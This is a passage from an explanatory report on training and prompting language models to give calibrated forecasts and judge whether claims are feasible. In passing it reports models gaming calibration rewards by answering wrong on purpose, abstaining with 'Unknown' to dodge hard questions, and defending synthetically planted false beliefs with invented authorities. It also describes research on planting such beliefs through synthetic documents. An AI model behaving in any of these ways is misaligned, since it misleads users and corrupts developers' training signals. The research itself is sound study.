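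5. Adjust the model so that its better forecasts become more likely.

*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used the logarithmic score and about 5,000 questions generated from news. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) later compared five scoring rules on a larger model. The table shows results before and after training from these two studies and the Polymarket study.

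| Model | Test questions | Brier penalty | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B (seven forecasts combined after training) | 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.215 → 0.190 | 9 → 6 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 293 from Metaculus | 0.247 → 0.179 | 22 → 10 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B (logarithmic score) | 965 from news | 0.186 → 0.165 | 11 → 4 points |

The middle model's improvement looks the most impressive partly because it forecast very poorly at first, given that always answering 50% scores 0.25. It still beat a model of the same generation seven times its size. The Polymarket model beat OpenAI's o1, which scored 0.202, but not the market's own prices, which scored 0.151.

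Training improved GPT-OSS-120B's calibration much more than its ability to tell which events would happen. Before training, the model gave the event that happened a higher probability than the one that did not in 72% of pairs. This rose to 74% after training with the logarithmic score and 75% with the Brier score.

The trained versions also gave low probabilities more often. Only 27% of the events in the training data and 28.5% of those in the test happened, so lower forecasts would have helped even if the model had learned nothing about particular events. On subjects where most events happen, the same tendency would make forecasts worse. According to the study, results may depend on how common the events are.

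The comparison does not show which scoring rule best teaches a model to distinguish 2% from zero. The researchers limited all forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, which removed the logarithmic score's infinite penalty for giving a 0% chance to something that then happens. They also trained most versions only once, so small differences between the rules may be due to chance.

Another weakness of yes-or-no questions is that bad reasoning often gets the right answer by chance. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) therefore used open-ended questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. They used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into 52,000 questions. More than 40% of the questions selected at an intermediate stage contained their own answers, and training on unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting.

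The finished 8-billion-parameter model had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B on new open-ended questions. It also became better calibrated on three ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, so some of what it learned carried over. But training only on open-ended questions did not improve yes-or-no forecasts, so the researchers had to include both types. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that nobody has tested this model in expert tournaments or with real money.

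Chandak and colleagues mention that newspapers report some scientific breakthroughs late, so the articles that the model reads may already contain signs of the result. Training on questions about these breakthroughs would teach the model to recognize that a breakthrough has already happened, which is much easier than judging whether one is possible.

Most of these studies gave the model news that someone else had gathered. *FutureWorld* (2026) has the model search for evidence while questions are still open and rewards it once they resolve. That could teach a model when to search and what to search for, which ChatGPT had trouble with after the capture of Maduro.

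### Outcomes that are rare or years away

Training can't reward a forecast about 2035 until 2035. The questions used to compare scoring rules all resolved within 7 to 90 days, which is long enough for an election but too short to develop a new kind of reactor.

Developers can avoid the delay by rewarding a model for matching a market price. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) did this with the 512 most heavily traded yes-or-no questions on Polymarket, and its small models beat the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A price is also more informative than an outcome when an event is rare. If an event has a 2% chance, the outcome will usually be "no", which seems to reward a forecast of zero, but a price of 2% shows immediately that zero is too low.

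A model trained on crowd forecasts also learns the crowd's mistakes. If developers had used the superforecasters' 2022 estimates as training targets, the model would have learned to give AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-level result at the mathematical olympiad.

Developers can also leave the model as it is and correct its probabilities afterward. If events that it gives 20% happen only 10% of the time, a formula can turn each 20% into about 10%. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tested this on predictions about biology experiments. The correction barely changed how well the models separated likely results from unlikely ones. It also requires past outcomes from the same field, so it can't be used for a new kind of experiment. This is the reference class problem again, because the formula's accuracy depends on how closely the old cases match the new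 one.

### Rewarding stated confidence

Damani and colleagues changed the reward so that confidence counts. The model gives an answer and the probability $q$ that the answer is right. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

The second term is the Brier penalty.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average if right half the time | Average if right 90% of the time |
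|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.65 |

A model does better by stating a confidence that matches how often it is right, such as 50% if it is right half the time or 90% if it is right 90% of the time. Under the ordinary reward, the confidence it states would make no difference.

The formula also keeps the incentive to answer correctly. A model that honestly states its chance $p$ of being right earns an average reward of $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the model earns the most by giving the answer most likely to be right.

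Not every scoring rule has this property. If the logarithmic score replaced the Brier penalty, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right would receive an average reward of about −0.31. A deliberately absurd answer given with almost no confidence would receive about zero, so the model would do better by being wrong on purpose. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this confidence reward hacking and shows that it can happen on practical datasets. Plain yes-or-no forecasts avoid this problem because the model states only a probability and gives no separate answer that it could deliberately get wrong.

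Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that favor overconfidence or underconfidence, and models trained with them tended to show the same bias. The formula in the table favors neither, which suits an AI advisor if wrongly dismissing an unprecedented outcome is as serious as wrongly accepting one.

On the kind of question used in training, the new reward cut the calibration error from 37 points to 3 and lowered accuracy by less than one point. On the six other sets of questions, the error was 21 points, compared with 46 for the ordinary reward and 40 for the untrained model. An advisor whose confidence is off by 21 points on average is still unreliable, despite the improvement. The model also sometimes assigned high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

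Another experiment, reported in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026), found that calibration gains from training with a Brier reward did not carry over to a new subject. The training reduced calibration error on trivia questions from 42 points to 16, but on school mathematics problems the error was 33 points, slightly worse than the untrained model's 32. A different training target, based on a measure of uncertainty called entropy, reduced the mathematics error to 3 points. Whether calibration spreads to new subjects therefore depends on the training method, and a developer has to test it for each subject that matters.

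These trivia questions all had known answers, which the model might or might not find. When a user asks whether an untried machine will work, nobody knows the answer, and the uncertainty is about the world as well as the model's own ability. Good calibration on trivia is therefore only weak evidence of good calibration on questions like this.

### What prompts achieve

Instructing a model takes much less work than training it, but instructions have achieved little. When Damani and colleagues asked the model trained with the ordinary reward to analyze its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its calibration error fell from 37 points to 34. The model trained with the new reward had an error of 9 points without the analysis.

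In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 38 prompts on four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 100 forecasting questions. In one prompt, they told the model to start from the historical frequency of similar events and then adjust for the details of the case, which is almost exactly Kahneman's advice.

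| Instruction | Change in Brier penalty (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Reason in terms of frequencies | −0.014 |
| Start from the base rate | −0.011 |
| Consider several reference classes | −0.004 |
| Reason with Bayes' rule | +0.030 |

Even the best of these improvements was small compared with the average penalty of a little over 0.21, and none was statistically significant. The two prompts about base rates and frequencies may have done nothing except lower the average forecast by about two and a half points, which helps on any set of questions where most events don't happen.

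The instruction to use Bayes' rule made forecasts significantly worse. It also made them more extreme, averaging 20 points from 50% compared with 13 for the plain question. This is probably because the models had no data from which to estimate likelihood ratios, so they multiplied by invented ones. In a second experiment, which included the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini, no prompt reliably improved accuracy either.

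These models are old and had to answer without any news. Newer ones might make better use of the same instructions. Still, a developer shouldn't expect to fix a model's judgment by adding a sentence about base rates to its standing instructions.

### Planting claims with synthetic documents

Developers can also change what a model asserts by training it on documents written for that purpose. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used this method to plant false claims and test how deeply a model would absorb them. For each claim, they described a world in which it was true, then had a language model write and revise news articles, textbook passages and other documents set in that world. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 such documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

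A model trained on the claim that cakes usually bake at 450°F, instead of 350°F, not only repeated the claim but also applied it to related tasks, such as writing software for an oven. Claims learned in training usually persisted through several rounds of argument with another model that pointed out contradictions, while claims only stated in the prompt lasted until someone challenged them.

Claims that conflicted with basic knowledge were more fragile. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

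Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, used documents covering up to 10,000 false claims to train one small model to accept any claim in a marked part of its prompt. They tested it on simple questions about claims not used in training. Before training, the model answered as if the claim were true, without citing the prompt, 9% of the time. That rose to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. The trained model held to the claims less firmly when challenged than models trained on one claim each.

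The trained model also defended the claims. In one example, it invented supporting authorities and dismissed the truth as outdated. Models trained on a single false claim also became worse at telling real things from invented ones.

The experiments suggest that a developer worried about wrong dismissal could train a model to believe a claim such as "experts who call something impossible are usually wrong". But the model would then apply Clarke's law to every proposal, including the EmDrive, and might invent reasons for doing so. Training it to believe the opposite claim, that revolutionary inventions nearly always fail, would make it doubt proposals just as indiscriminately.

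A conclusion can also go out of date. If a model had been trained in August 2026 to insist that the Riemann hypothesis was unproved, it might have argued with users about it in December. A model that weighs evidence would have changed its answer after reading about the computer-checked proof.

A model trained to reach a fixed conclusion also mishandles weaker evidence. It gives much the same estimate whether a design analysis has a likelihood ratio of ten, which should move the estimate a long way, or a ratio of one, which should not move it at all.

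Models need practice at weighing evidence. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2026) gave small open models 1,613 news items about Metaculus questions and compared the models' forecast revisions with those of the site's users. The models tended to change their forecasts too little. Part of this difference may be reasonable, because the users had probably read more than the one item each model was given. In Lu and Zhang's experiment, other small models raised their forecasts too much as they read more articles, so a general instruction to update more, or to update less, would not solve the problem.

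Synthetic documents are better suited to teaching facts. They could cover events since a model's training cutoff, or the full record of a reference class, including the failures.

### Why abstaining and hedging do not help

For most questions about the future, "I don't know" doesn't give users what they need, even though training a model to say it looks like a safe way to prevent both errors. It would still have been a better answer than ChatGPT's denial of Maduro's capture.

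Tan and colleagues describe an existing scoring scheme that encourages abstention when confidence is low. A right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0, and a wrong answer scores $-t/(1-t)$, where $t$ is the confidence above which answering is worthwhile. If $t$ is 75%, a wrong answer scores −3. The table shows the answer a model should give under this scheme when asked whether an event will happen.

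| True chance of the event | Average reward for "no" | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.92 | "No" |
| 20% | 0.20 | "No" |
| 40% | −0.60 | "I don't know" |

The model answers "no" whether the probability is 2% or 20%, although a city deciding how much to spend on flood defenses needs to know the difference. At 40%, it gives the user no estimate. The scheme can therefore teach the model to wrongly dismiss events that are unlikely but worth preparing for.

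Models can also abstain to avoid difficult questions. When Chandak and colleagues rewarded their model with the Brier score alone, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time, because a correct but unsure guess earned little. Adding a reward for accuracy reduced this to about 4% and improved the forecasts. Damani and colleagues cite tests in which training models to reason often made them worse at abstaining when they should.

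Hedging every answer moves some wrong dismissals closer to the truth, but it also turns correct rejections into wrong acceptances. For example, a model that gave every event in the scoring-rule study's training data a 27% chance would be perfectly calibrated on that data, but it would also give a perpetual motion machine a 27% chance of working.

### The shortage of hard feasible examples

To learn about feasibility, a model needs difficult examples of both sound and unsound claims, but SFBench's specialists found the unsound ones much easier to write. Costello and colleagues describe one way to write an unsound claim. The writer increases the share of one element in an alloy until the alloy changes structure and becomes brittle, then claims that someone used it for a job that requires a ductile metal. No paper mentions the alloy, so a model has to reason about it, and specialists readily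 agree that the claim is wrong.

Nothing similar works for feasible claims. A small change to a known result usually gives a claim that is obviously feasible, and after a large change, the specialists can't agree on feasibility without an experiment. The writers also had to choose claims that a colleague could assess, which excludes many of the disputed ideas that users ask about.

Training could teach a model to reject whatever looks strange if most of the strange-looking claims it sees are unsound. Suppose a training set has 500 sound claims, of which 50 look strange, and 500 unsound ones, of which 400 look strange. A model that rejects every strange claim and accepts every ordinary one gets 850 of the 1,000 right, but it rejects all 50 sound claims that look strange. Including equal numbers of sound and unsound claims doesn't prevent this, because the unsound ones still look strange far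 more often.

Recent experiments could supply the missing training examples. A surprising result published after a model's knowledge cutoff is new to the model, and the experiment has already shown whether the outcome is feasible. Unpublished laboratory results would be better, because a search can't find them. Each claim needs a date, as SFBench recommends, because a new technique can make something feasible that wasn't before.

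### What developers ask for

Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to hold calibrated views based on evidence and sound reasoning, even if they conflict with the positions of official scientific or government bodies. It also asks Claude to examine speculative ideas critically and not offer empty validation. Together, these instructions address the mistakes of wrongly dismissing a claim and wrongly accepting one.

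OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, asks the model to express uncertainty that matches its real confidence, especially when the uncertainty would affect what the user does. On disputed subjects, it puts more weight on describing the significant views fairly, particularly those that reliable sources support. This protects users from cranks, but it helps less when reliable sources have not yet considered a new idea or rely on an outdated record.

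The Model Spec also ranks answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. This ranking works for questions with known answers but is hard to apply to a forecast of 10%, which is neither right nor wrong when the event happens. A developer who turned the ranking into a reward would need a scoring rule for such forecasts.

Neither document gives a method for weighing a base rate against a physical argument. A model may also fall short of what such rules aim for, as Claude Sonnet 5's slightly more frequent "wet blanket" replies show.

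### A proposed training set

The design proposed below is based on this evidence but is untested. It has four parts because no single source of answers covers everything an advisor has to judge.

| Part | Where the right answers come from | What it should teach |
|---|---|---|
| Matched physical claims | Specialists, and experiments finished after the model's cutoff | Strange claims can be sound, and familiar ones can be unsound |
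| Dated forecasts | Outcomes, or market and expert forecasts for distant dates | How often things come true in different fields |
| Altered evidence | Bayes' rule, applied to invented records | How far each piece of evidence should move a probability |
| Surprising reports, true and false | Later reporting | When to search before answering |

Among the physical claims, strange ones should be sound as often as ordinary ones, so that strangeness doesn't predict whether a claim is sound. Developers should choose the dated forecasts the same way as in the test for both errors, so that successes appear in their natural proportion. If 2% of forecasts come true, a set of 10,000 will include only about 200 successes. Adding more would make the lesson more vivid but teach the wrong base rate.

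Altering the evidence teaches models most directly how to weigh it against precedent. Each item would describe an invented archive of past proposals, followed by a new proposal. In one version, the evidence about the new proposal would be ten times as common among past successes as among failures. In another it would be three times as common, and in another equally common, so the correct probability would differ each time. Some versions would add pages of material on the same topic that should not change the answer, because models have reacted badly to such material. In others, the records of failed projects would be described as missing, and the model should explain why the apparent ratio is too high.

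For forecasts, the reward should be the logarithmic score, with a floor to limit the damage from errors in the answer key, and the algorithm should not divide by the spread of each group's scores. For questions with a definite answer, it should be Damani and colleagues' formula. Claims that break a well-tested law need a separate label, because a floor of 0.1% would otherwise stop the model from learning to call a perpetual motion machine impossible.

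Developers should keep whole fields, such as batteries or spaceflight, out of the training set and use them only to test whether the trained model gives precedent too much or too little weight.
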